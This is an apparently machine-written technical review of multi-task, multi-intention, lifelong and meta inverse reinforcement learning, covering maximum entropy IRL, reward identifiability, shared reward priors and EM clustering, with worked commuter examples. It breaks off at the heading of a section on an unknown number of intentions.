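# Inverse reinforcement learning across many tasks and demonstrators

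## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why one task is rarely enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each state of an environment, or each action in a state. IRL assumes that the demonstrator, the person, animal or program being observed, acts so as to collect a high total score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores highly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses for IRL, which were acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert's example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

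The usual reason for inferring a demonstrator's reward, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), is that the reward still holds when the environment changes slightly, so a planner can use it to work out new actions. Copying the demonstrator's actions is simpler, but a slight change in the environment can make the copied actions useless.

The standard methods infer one reward at a time, from demonstrations that share one goal. Since 2011, a separate line of research has tried to infer many rewards together, so that data about one goal or person help infer the rewards for others.

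### The model and the inverse problem

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics T(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value in a state is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The inverse problem is to infer r from demonstrations when the rest of the decision process is known, though some methods do not need the dynamics either. A task means one reward function to infer, together with the environment in which the demonstrator pursued it.

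For example, a commuter's trip to work might have three states: home, station and office. At home, the commuter can walk to the station or drive to the office. At the station, the only action is to take the train to the office, where the trip ends and there is no further reward. Walking earns a reward of 0, driving earns 1 and taking the train earns 4. We set γ to 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short. The long-run value of walking is then 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the value of driving is 1.

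A flawless commuter would walk every day. That record would say very little, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so explains it equally well. People also make mistakes, and a model that allows none cannot account for a single morning in the car. Most modern methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions in proportion to the exponential of their long-run value:

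π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

The sum in Q is over next states, and the sum in V is over actions. This policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of the action probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) includes a temperature λ that sets the size of the bonus. A high λ makes the action probabilities more even, and as λ goes to zero the policy approaches the optimal one. With λ = 1, the commuter walks with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, and drives with probability 0.27. An all-zero reward would make walking and driving equally likely, so it no longer fits the commuter's behaviour.

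### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this picture of the demonstrator into a method of estimation. With deterministic dynamics, they gave each possible trajectory τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e. Among all distributions that match the demonstrator's average visits to each feature of the environment, this one has the greatest entropy, which means it adds no preference that the data do not call for.

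Maximum entropy IRL picks the reward under which the demonstrations are most likely. The log-probability of a demonstration is R(τ) − log Z. Differentiating R(τ) with respect to the score of one action gives the number of times the demonstrator took it, and differentiating log Z gives the number of times a soft-optimal learner with the current reward would be expected to take it. The gradient is therefore

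demonstrated visits − the learner's expected visits,

with later visits discounted if rewards are. Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected visits in two sweeps. A backward sweep from the end of the trajectory gives the action probabilities in each state, and a forward sweep from the start carries those probabilities through the dynamics and adds up the visits. The search then raises the score of whatever the demonstrator did more often than the learner would, lowers the rest, and repeats.

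Suppose the commuter's record shows 73 walks in 100 mornings and the search starts with every score at zero. Those scores predict 50 walks, so the search raises the scores for walking and the train and lowers the score for driving. It stops at 0.44 for walking, −0.44 for driving and 0.22 for the train. These scores predict the record exactly, but they are very different from the true scores of 0, 1 and 4.

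When the dynamics are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories biases the learner towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky, outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that this happens because trajectory entropy is the sum of the randomness of the actions and the randomness of the transitions. Ziebart's later version maximises only the causal entropy, which is the randomness of the actions given the current state, and leads to the soft-optimal policy above. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic.

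Much Bayesian work uses a similar model, in which the exponent contains the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. Ziebart and colleagues object to this model using a small road map in which three routes of equal reward connect the same two points, and two of the routes share their first turn. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-value model gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others, so a route's probability depends on where the forks are.

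Both sweeps need a known model of the dynamics and a state space small enough to go through. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL, which replaces the sweeps with sampling. The method trains a policy π alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from a demonstration: D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)). The discriminator learns only f, since π(a|s) comes from the policy. Each round collects trajectories from π, trains D to separate them from the demonstrations, and then improves π using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere and f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This f is a valid reward for the original environment, but it scores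 each action by what the demonstrator would do there, so it depends on that environment's dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and kept g, which depends only on the state. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs and trained it afresh. It scored 130.3 with g, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward and −58.8 with a copied policy.

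### Different rewards, same behaviour

The term γh(s′) − h(s) comes from potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition does not change which policies are optimal, where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state.

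If the station has a potential of 6 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the reward for walking becomes 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, the reward for driving stays at 1, and the reward for taking the train becomes 4 − 6 = −2. The long-run value of walking is still 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, so the commuter still walks 73% of the time. The true reward describes someone who likes trains and is indifferent to walking, while the shaped reward describes someone who likes the walk and puts up with the train. Because both rewards predict the same choices, a longer record of those choices would not show which one is correct.

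| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Gradient search from zero | Log of action probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk (from home) | 0 | 3 | 0.44 | −0.31 |
| Drive (from home) | 1 | 1 | −0.44 | −1.31 |
| Train (from station) | 4 | −2 | 0.22 | 0 |

All four columns produce the same mornings. Cao and colleagues give the size of the family they belong to. For a soft-optimal policy π in a known environment, one can choose any value function v whatever, and exactly one reward goes with it:

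r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

So there is one free number for every state. The commuter's world has four scores to find, counting the zero for staying at the office, and the record fixes only the share of mornings on foot, leaving three free numbers. A reward is identifiable when unlimited demonstrations determine it up to changes that never affect behaviour, and the commuter's reward is not identifiable. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes IRL as inherently ill-posed for this reason.

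The freedom is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the station closes and the footpath now leads straight to the office. Under the true reward, walking is worth 0 and driving is worth 1, so the commuter should drive. Walking scores higher in each of the other three columns because those scores still include the value of a train ride that is no longer available. Cao and colleagues also showed that several sufficiently different environments can remove the freedom.

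The distance between an inferred reward and the true one is therefore a poor measure of success. Arora and Doshi also reject the distance between policies, since a mistake in a single state may ruin the task or have no effect. They recommend a measure that this report calls the value difference, which is the true reward earned by the best policy for the true reward, minus the true reward earned by the best policy for the inferred one. For the shaped reward, the value difference at home is 2 − 2 = 0 while the trains run and 1 − 0 = 1 after the station closes. So a value difference means little without the environment in which it was measured. It can also be computed only when the experimenter knows the true reward, as in simulations.

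### What a single task leaves out

Even when the environment stays the same, a single task tends to supply too little data. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in the demonstrator's temperature. A demonstrator who rarely errs gives clear information about the reward but visits only a narrow part of the state space, while one who errs often covers more of it but has flatter choice probabilities, which carry less information. Demonstrations are also hard to collect. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must open doors. Nobody will demonstrate every type of door knob, and a neural network fitted to a handful of demonstrations is unlikely to generalise.

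One remedy is to pool the data and fit a single reward. Ziebart and colleagues did this with 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles. Routes predicted from the resulting reward shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. However, the reward describes the drivers' collective preferences, so it doesn't capture an individual driver's dislike of motorways.

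Keeping the rewards separate brings the ambiguity back. Two commuters with different rewards in the same three states have six unknown reward values instead of three, so data from one task doesn't help infer the other's reward unless some assumption relates the two rewards. The methods differ mainly in this assumption, which may be that the rewards come from a common distribution, that there are only a few distinct rewards, or that all the rewards combine the same components. If the assumption is wrong, using data from other tasks can reduce accuracy on one task, which is called negative transfer.

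### Four problems with similar names

Researchers have posed problems that differ in what varies between demonstrations (the reward, the dynamics or the demonstrator) and in whether each demonstration is labelled with its task. The problems also differ in whether the tasks arrive together or in sequence, and in whether the aim is to explain the tasks at hand or to learn a new one quickly. The table gives the typical answers.

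| Problem | What varies | Labels | Arrival | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task IRL | Reward, often with the demonstrator | Yes | Together | A reward for each given task |
| Multi-intention IRL | Reward | No | Together | The number of distinct rewards, and each of them |
| Lifelong IRL | Reward | Yes | In sequence | Each new task, with help from earlier ones |
| Meta-IRL | Reward, sometimes the environment | Usually | Together, then a new task | The new task's reward from one or a few demonstrations |

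Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the multi-task problem to cover both one expert attempting different tasks and different experts attempting the same task with different preferences. The two cases are mathematically the same because each demonstration has one unknown reward. They measured success by summing the value differences across all tasks. This total can improve while one task gets worse, so it can hide negative transfer.

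In multi-intention IRL the labels are missing. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) defines the problem as one where each trajectory comes from the optimal policy of one of K behavioural modes, each mode has its own reward, and the learner must find both K and the rewards. An intention is one of these rewards. A mode can represent a strategy as well as a goal, so two habitual routes to the same office may count as two intentions. Tran and colleagues contrast multi-intention methods, which sort the demonstrators among a few rewards, with their own multi-task method, which returns a distinct reward for each demonstrator.

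*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning on tasks that arrive in sequence. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton were concerned that users would have to give many demonstrations of every task if a versatile machine learned each in isolation. A lifelong learner uses knowledge from earlier tasks to learn the next one.

Meta-IRL aims to infer a new task's reward from very few demonstrations, rather than to recover good rewards for the tasks used in training. Xu and colleagues divide the tasks into a meta-training set, from which the method learns what the rewards have in common, and a test set of new tasks from the same distribution. The categories can overlap. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, meta-train on unlabelled demonstrations, as in multi-intention IRL, and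 then infer the reward of a new task from a single demonstration. The names are also used loosely. Xu and colleagues count the clustering of unlabelled demonstrations as multi-task IRL, so the four questions are a better guide to a paper's problem than the name the paper gives it.

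## Reward priors shared across tasks, from 2011

Before 2011, a researcher with demonstrations of several tasks could either fit a reward to each task alone or pool the demonstrations and fit one reward to all of them. Separate fits share no information, so one short demonstration of a task reveals little about its reward, however much data the other tasks have. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) describes the result of pooling as an averaged reward that fits no individual demonstrator well. Tran and colleagues found that rewards inferred from pooled data stayed poor even as they raised the number of recorded decisions per task from 100 to 10,000.

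Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a compromise in which every task has its own reward but all the rewards come from one unknown distribution. They built on their single-task model from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), which puts a prior on the reward and another on how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions, then infers both from the demonstration. In tests of the single-task model on 100 randomly generated environments, policies computed from the inferred rewards earned more of the demonstrator's true reward than the demonstrator did. This is possible because the demonstrator makes random mistakes that a planner with the right reward would avoid.

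### A distribution over rewards

The multi-task model describes how the demonstrations came about in four steps:

1. A hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over distributions, supplies a distribution of rewards ψ and a gamma distribution of inverse temperatures.
2. Each task m receives its own reward ρ_m, drawn from ψ.
3. Each task also receives its own inverse temperature c_m, drawn from the gamma distribution. A high c_m means few mistakes.
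4. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(c_m Q\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards.

The researcher chooses the hyperprior and observes only the demonstrations. If ψ were known, the posterior would split into a separate factor for each task, and one task's data would provide no information about another's reward. The tasks therefore share information only because ψ is uncertain. A demonstration of one task changes the estimate of ψ, which in turn changes the estimates of the other tasks' rewards.

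Doubling every reward and halving c_m leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of the rewards separately from c_m. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fixed the scale by requiring each reward function to be non-negative and to sum to one over the states. Their prior was a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

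The simplest algorithm for computing the posterior draws K candidates from the hyperprior, and for each candidate it draws a reward and an inverse temperature for every task. It then computes the probability p_m of the actions in task m's demonstration given that task's draws. Each candidate's weight is the product of p_m over all tasks, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. The estimate of task m's reward is the weighted average of its K draws. A candidate gets much weight only if its draws fit the demonstrations in every task, so most draws contribute little to the estimate. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which proposes new values and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit, did slightly better in the paper's tests.

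### A prior on how well the demonstrator acts

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the softmax formula in step 4 awkward and hard to justify. Their second model replaces it with a prior on the demonstrator's loss, which is the value the demonstrator gives up by not acting optimally. The method first infers a posterior over policies directly from the recorded actions and samples K policies from it. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward, it computes the policy's largest loss in any state. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if this loss is below ε. Given ε, every reward for which the policy is ε-optimal is equally plausible, and the others are ruled out. Finally, the method averages over the K policies and over ε, using the prior to weight the values of ε.

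The commuter from the earlier example illustrates the averaging. Suppose a sampled policy walks on 73% of mornings and there are two candidate rewards. Under the first, walking is worth 1 more than driving, so the policy loses 0.27. Under the second, driving is worth 1 more, so it loses 0.73. For ε between 0.27 and 0.73, only the first reward remains a candidate, and for larger ε both do. If the prior on ε is exponential with rate 1, the first reward gets a probability of 68% and the second 32%. A rate of 5, which implies much smaller losses on average, raises the first reward's probability to 95%.

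This model also comes with a guarantee on the number of samples. For a finite set of rewards with values between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value function that sampling causes is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.95, values can range from 0 to 20, and the bound is 6.1 for 100 sampled policies and 0.70 for 10,000. The bound covers only sampling error, so a short demonstration can still leave the reward uncertain. It also does not extend to infinite sets of rewards.

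*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) tested the two-step method of inferring policies first and then rewards. Each agent pursues its own rewards and, to an unknown degree, those of the others. The demonstrations came from softmax policies, which should favour a method that assumes softmax behaviour. Even so, the two-step method estimated the degree of altruism with an error of 0.024, compared with 0.040 for the softmax-based method and 1 for random guessing. This result depended on measuring suboptimality by how far each agent's action probabilities were from a softmax response. When the method instead used the value an agent could gain by changing its policy, which is closer to the 2011 definition, the error rose to 0.392.

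### The first experiments

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first tried the softmax model on a chain, a small environment whose states form a row. They divided 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The model's advantage over an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour, grew with the number of tasks. Part of this growth may come from the imitator getting worse, since it had 10 demonstrations when there was a single task but only one per task when there were 10.

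On a single five-state chain with plenty of data, the optimality model was consistently better than the imitator, while the softmax model converged slowly. The optimality model samples policies that already fit the data, whereas the softmax model draws rewards from the prior without regard to the data.

The larger experiment used random environments with four actions, each leading to a different quarter of the states. There were 20 tasks, with one 50-step demonstration of each. The earlier single-reward model, given all the demonstrations, produced better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the multi-task model clearly improved on it. With more tasks, the multi-task model improved further, while the single-reward model slowly got worse because it assumed the same reward for every demonstration.

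These results are good evidence against pooling. They are weaker evidence on whether the shared assumption holds in practice, because Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated the rewards from the same kind of hierarchy that the model assumes.

### What a shared prior does to an estimate

Statisticians call this compromise partial pooling. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) applies it to groups of engineering structures, using a hierarchy that usually consists of normal distributions.

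A small example with normal distributions shows the effect. Suppose we want to know how much two commuters prefer walking to driving, and each demonstration gives a noisy reading of this number with variance σ² = 4. Commuter A has 36 readings with an average of 2.0. Commuter B has 4 readings with an average of −0.8, which suggests a preference for driving. The prior says that commuters' true preferences vary around an unknown shared mean μ with variance τ² = 1. The estimate for commuter i is

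w_i × (own average) + (1 − w_i) × μ, where w_i = n_i / (n_i + σ²/τ²)

and n_i is the number of readings. This gives w = 36/40 = 0.9 for A and 4/8 = 0.5 for B. The best estimate of μ weights the two averages in the same proportions: (0.9 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.4 = 1.0.

| Method | Commuter A | Commuter B |
|---|---|---|
| Each fitted alone | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| All readings pooled | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Shared prior | 1.9 | 0.1 |

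The prior barely moves A but pulls B halfway from −0.8 to the shared mean of 1.0, because B's own data are weak. Averaged over commuters drawn from this distribution, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.68 for B, but only from 0.111 to 0.107 for A. The benefit goes almost entirely to tasks with little data. The example also assumes that τ², which measures how much tasks vary, is known. In practice it has to be estimated from the data, which is hard with only two tasks.

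### From prior to penalty

Sampling from a hierarchy of rewards is slow because every draw requires solving a planning problem. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged the 2011 inference problem intractable even for moderately sized environments. Searching only for the most probable rewards takes less computation. A normal prior then acts as a penalty on a reward's squared distance from the mean, because the logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a multiple of that squared distance.

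Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, used a penalty of this kind for a single demonstrator performing many tasks. They assumed that the demonstrator has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. A robot at home, for example, faces the same floor plan every day and only its destination changes. Their method trains one neural network for the baseline r_b and one for each task's reward r_i, minimising

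Σ_i [ −log p(demonstrations of task i | r_i) + D(r_i, r_b) ],

where D penalises the difference between the two rewards. They compared four versions of D in simulated path planning over hilly terrain, with up to 16 destinations and up to 10 demonstrations of each. Sharing improved the correlation between inferred and true rewards significantly, and the Huber penalty did best on average. This penalty is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. It probably suits the problem because the tasks differ by a large bonus at a single state, the destination, which a fully quadratic penalty would punish heavily. A penalty based on the entropy of the differences did very badly.

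Li and Burdick also applied the method to the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight in directions named by a physician. Correlations between the inferred rewards and the ideal rewards for those directions ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. Li and Burdick attributed the variation to differences in the patients' ability to follow instructions. Errors in the inference could also have caused it, and they can't be ruled out because nobody knows the patients' true rewards.

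Gleave and Habryka added the penalty to maximum entropy IRL, in its causal form. For task i with reward parameters θ_i, their method maximises

log p(demonstrations of task i | θ_i) − (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the average of the current estimates for all tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty, like 1/τ² in the commuter example. The gradient is the usual one with one more term:

demonstrated visits − the learner's expected visits − λ(θ_i − θ̄).

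If a demonstration gives no information about a parameter, the first two terms cancel and the last term moves the parameter to the average of the other tasks. A single demonstration therefore only needs to provide information about how its task differs from the others.

Gleave and Habryka tested their method on a 9×9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Silver is valuable under reward A, gold under reward B and both under reward A+B, while dirt, grass and lava have the same values under all three. They gave the method 1,000 demonstrations for two of the rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. They did not tell it what each square contained, so it had to learn a score for each square. With two demonstrations of the third task, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run one was enough. They describe the single-task method as needing hundreds of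 demonstrations. Its best run needed at least 50, and several runs still earned a negative total reward after 100.

Pooling the demonstrations worked for A+B, because a good policy for A or B is also nearly optimal for A+B, but it never earned a positive total reward on A or B. The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered most when data were scarce. A λ of 0.1 gave the best results, while 0.01 and 1 gave results that varied widely between runs. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the stronger penalty made the third task too sensitive to the demonstrations of the other two. By 20 demonstrations, all three values of λ gave near-optimal results.

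### A trial with neural networks

The grid method needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Adversarial IRL needs neither, but it represents the reward with a neural network. Penalising differences between the parameters of two networks is unreliable because a tiny change in one parameter may change the reward completely, while a large change in another has no effect on it.

Gleave and Habryka therefore tried Reptile, a gradient-based meta-learning method that searches for good starting parameters φ. It repeatedly picks a task, runs a few steps of adversarial IRL from φ to reach parameters θ, and moves φ a fraction α of the way towards θ: φ ← φ + α(θ − φ). The starting point φ plays a similar role to θ̄, but short training, rather than an explicit penalty, keeps each task's parameters near it.

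The test environment was a car in a valley with a flag on each summit. Reaching the correct flag gives a reward of 100, and reaching the other gives -100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, ordinary adversarial IRL solved the task from a handful of demonstrations, so Reptile had little to improve. When the side changed at random between episodes and the flag's colour marked the goal, ordinary adversarial IRL could not reliably find a good solution even from 100 demonstrations. Reptile failed too, since it can learn a useful starting point only if training on the individual tasks makes progress. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about adversarial IRL than about shared priors. Gleave and Habryka conjectured that the policy trained alongside the reward collapses to either going left or going right.

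### When a task does not belong

All these methods assume that the tasks resemble one another in a particular way, and a squared penalty can cause large errors when one of them does not. If μ is known in the commuter example and B's true preference is a distance δ from it, the expected squared error of B's estimate is 0.25 + 0.25δ², compared with 1 when B is fitted alone. The prior therefore reduces the error only when δ is below 1.73. At δ = 4 the error is 4.25, a clear case of negative transfer.

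Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, showed how to limit this damage in general statistical problems. They replace the squared distance between a task's estimate and the shared centre with the plain distance, multiplied by λ. If the tasks' own averages are close together, all the estimates become exactly equal, as in pooling. Otherwise no estimate moves more than λ from its own task's average, however far away the other tasks are. For m tasks with n readings each of variance 1, the mean squared error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

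1/(mn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n,

where a fraction ε of the tasks are outliers and the rest lie within δ of a common value. The first term is the error of perfect pooling, and the total is never much worse than the 1/n of separate fits. The recommended λ does not depend on δ or ε, so the researcher need not know in advance how similar the tasks are. The Huber penalty that worked best for Li and Burdick limits the pull of the baseline in a similar way. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) likewise treats outlier tasks as the main danger of pooling.

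The assumption can also fail without outliers. If half the commuters love walking and half hate it, the shared mean describes neither group, and a prior centred there pulls the estimates for both towards indifference. Katupilla and Lakshminath use a Dirichlet process prior, which allows several distinct rewards and lets their number be inferred.

### Combining rewards without sharing data

Demonstrations cannot always be collected in one place. In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its own data and sends only fitted parameters to a central server. In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) considered robots that pursue the same reward in environments with different dynamics. Assuming the same reward is stronger than assuming a shared prior, and corresponds to τ² = 0 in the commuter example.

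Each robot runs maximum entropy IRL on its own demonstrations and sends the resulting reward parameters to the server. The server evaluates every reward on the same grid of states and actions, adds a constant to make the values positive, and scales them to sum to one, so that each reward can be treated as a distribution over the grid. It then computes the Wasserstein barycenter, which is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance to the robots' distributions. Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. A least-squares fit converts the barycenter back into reward parameters.

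Suppose one robot's inferred reward peaks at the second square of a corridor and another's at the fourth. An ordinary average of the two has two half-height peaks, while their barycenter has a single peak at the third square. The barycenter is better if the third square was the goal of both robots and the reward estimates were noisy. But if the robots had different goals, the fused reward would send both to the wrong square.

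Millard and Baheri proved that the fused reward's error is at most a constant times the square root of the average local error. The theorem does not compare the barycenter with averaging, although they present it as proof that the barycenter is more faithful. The error of an ordinary average of the rewards is also bounded, by the average local error. Both guarantees require each robot's inferred reward to be close to the true one, and potential shaping can prevent this even with unlimited demonstrations.

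The experimental evidence is stronger. In grid worlds with different obstacles, the fused reward (the barycenter) led to success in 80% to 83% of trials in new environments, compared with 75% to 78% for averaged parameters, though results varied widely. When half the robots had cut their local training short, the barycenter succeeded in 85% of trials in the robots' own environments, compared with 80% for averaging. The two methods tied when no robots had cut training short. The computation grows with the square of the number of grid points, so Millard and Baheri had to use coarse grids for harder control problems, where the barycenter did noticeably worse than simple averaging.

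## Grouping unlabelled demonstrations by intention, from 2011

When demonstrators fall into distinct groups, fitting one reward to all of them is even worse than using a shared prior. Maximum entropy IRL matches the average visits in the data, and the average of two groups may describe neither. Suppose half the commuters in a town walk on 90% of mornings and the other half on 10%. A single reward fitted to everyone predicts walking on 50% of mornings, so the record of a commuter who walked on nine mornings and drove on the tenth has a probability of 0.001. Under a reward fitted only to the frequent walkers, the same record has a probability of 0.039.

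Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, produced the same effect with simulated cars on a five-lane road. In 25 demonstrations the driver overtook other cars and cut in front of them, and in another 25 stayed as far from them as possible. Maximum entropy IRL with a single reward led to a policy that was neither aggressive nor evasive. The likelihood of the demonstrations was about 10⁻¹¹ under this reward and 1.5 × 10⁻³ when each style had its own reward.

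If each demonstration is labelled with its goal, a researcher can fit one reward per label, but unlabelled recordings are much easier to collect. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) proposed inferring the missing labels and the rewards together. They give the example of a driver who goes to the shop carefully one day and rushes to a meeting the next.

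### Expectation-maximisation over rewards

Their model has K intentions. Intention j has a share ρ_j of the demonstrations and a reward θ_j · φ(s,a), where φ lists known features of the state and action and θ_j gives their weights. Each trajectory ξ_i follows the policy π_j of a single intention throughout. Its probability under that intention, p(ξ_i|θ_j), is the product of π_j(a|s) over its steps. The dynamics contribute the same factor under every intention, so the comparison can ignore them. The log-likelihood of all N trajectories is

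Σ_i log Σ_j ρ_j p(ξ_i|θ_j).

This is hard to maximise directly, because the sum inside the logarithm ties all the rewards together. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with missing data, alternates between two easier steps. The E-step keeps the rewards fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that trajectory i belongs to intention j:

z_ij = ρ_j p(ξ_i|θ_j) / Σ_k ρ_k p(ξ_i|θ_k).

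The M-step keeps these memberships fixed and maximises the expected log-likelihood of the trajectories and their labels:

Σ_i Σ_j z_ij log ρ_j + Σ_i Σ_j z_ij log p(ξ_i|θ_j).

The shares appear only in the first double sum and the rewards only in the second, so the M-step can optimise them separately. The best value of ρ_j is the average of z_ij over the trajectories. The best θ_j maximises Σ_i z_ij log p(ξ_i|θ_j), which is the usual IRL objective with each trajectory weighted by its membership. The M-step therefore consists of K ordinary IRL problems, which any method that accepts weighted demonstrations can solve.

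The procedure never lowers the likelihood. For any memberships, the M-step's objective plus the entropy of the memberships is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The E-step makes this bound equal to the log-likelihood, and the M-step then raises the bound.

Two commuters can illustrate one round. Each provides one trajectory, a record of three mornings. The current reward for intention A predicts walking on 70% of mornings, and the one for B predicts it on 40%. The first commuter walked on all three, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 under A and 0.4³ = 0.064 under B. Because the two intentions start with equal shares, the probability that this record belongs to A is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064) = 0.84.

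| Record | Probability under A | Probability under B | Membership of A | Membership of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, walk, walk | 0.343 | 0.064 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Drive, drive, walk | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The M-step sets the new shares to the column averages, 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. Weighted by membership, A's data contain 2.8 walks in 3.4 mornings, so its new reward predicts walking 82% of the time. B's new reward predicts 46%. The long-run value of walking is now 1.54 higher than that of driving under A, up from 0.85, and 0.18 lower under B. The next E-step raises the first record's membership in A to 0.89 and lowers the second record's to 0.20.

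Once EM has finished, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new trajectory belongs to each cluster. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the cluster rewards using these probabilities as weights. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for the averaged reward also has the highest expected value when the intention is uncertain. Potential shaping of the cluster rewards doesn't change this optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same, because an average of shaped rewards is a shaped version of the average.

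### The first clusters

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues began with a 5×5 grid containing puddles. One expert walked around the puddles on the way to the goal, and another ignored them. Given 12 trajectories and five clusters (K = 5), EM found two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. For example, after the first round it gave one trajectory by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert.

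In a harder test, one person drove a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. EM clustered these drives with K = 6 and then received a new drive in the Student style. The resulting policy scored higher on the Student's reward than policies learned from the new drive alone or from all the drives pooled. This shows that old data can help even without labels, provided the learner keeps the different intentions separate. But a person acting out four exaggerated styles probably produces cleaner clusters than ordinary traffic would.

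Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven IRL methods in the M-step, and the two that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations worked best. These were maximum entropy IRL and their own method, which follows the gradient of the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. Maximum entropy IRL had lagged behind in an earlier test with a single expert, and they attributed this to the shorter trajectories in that test.

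### When the number of intentions is unknown

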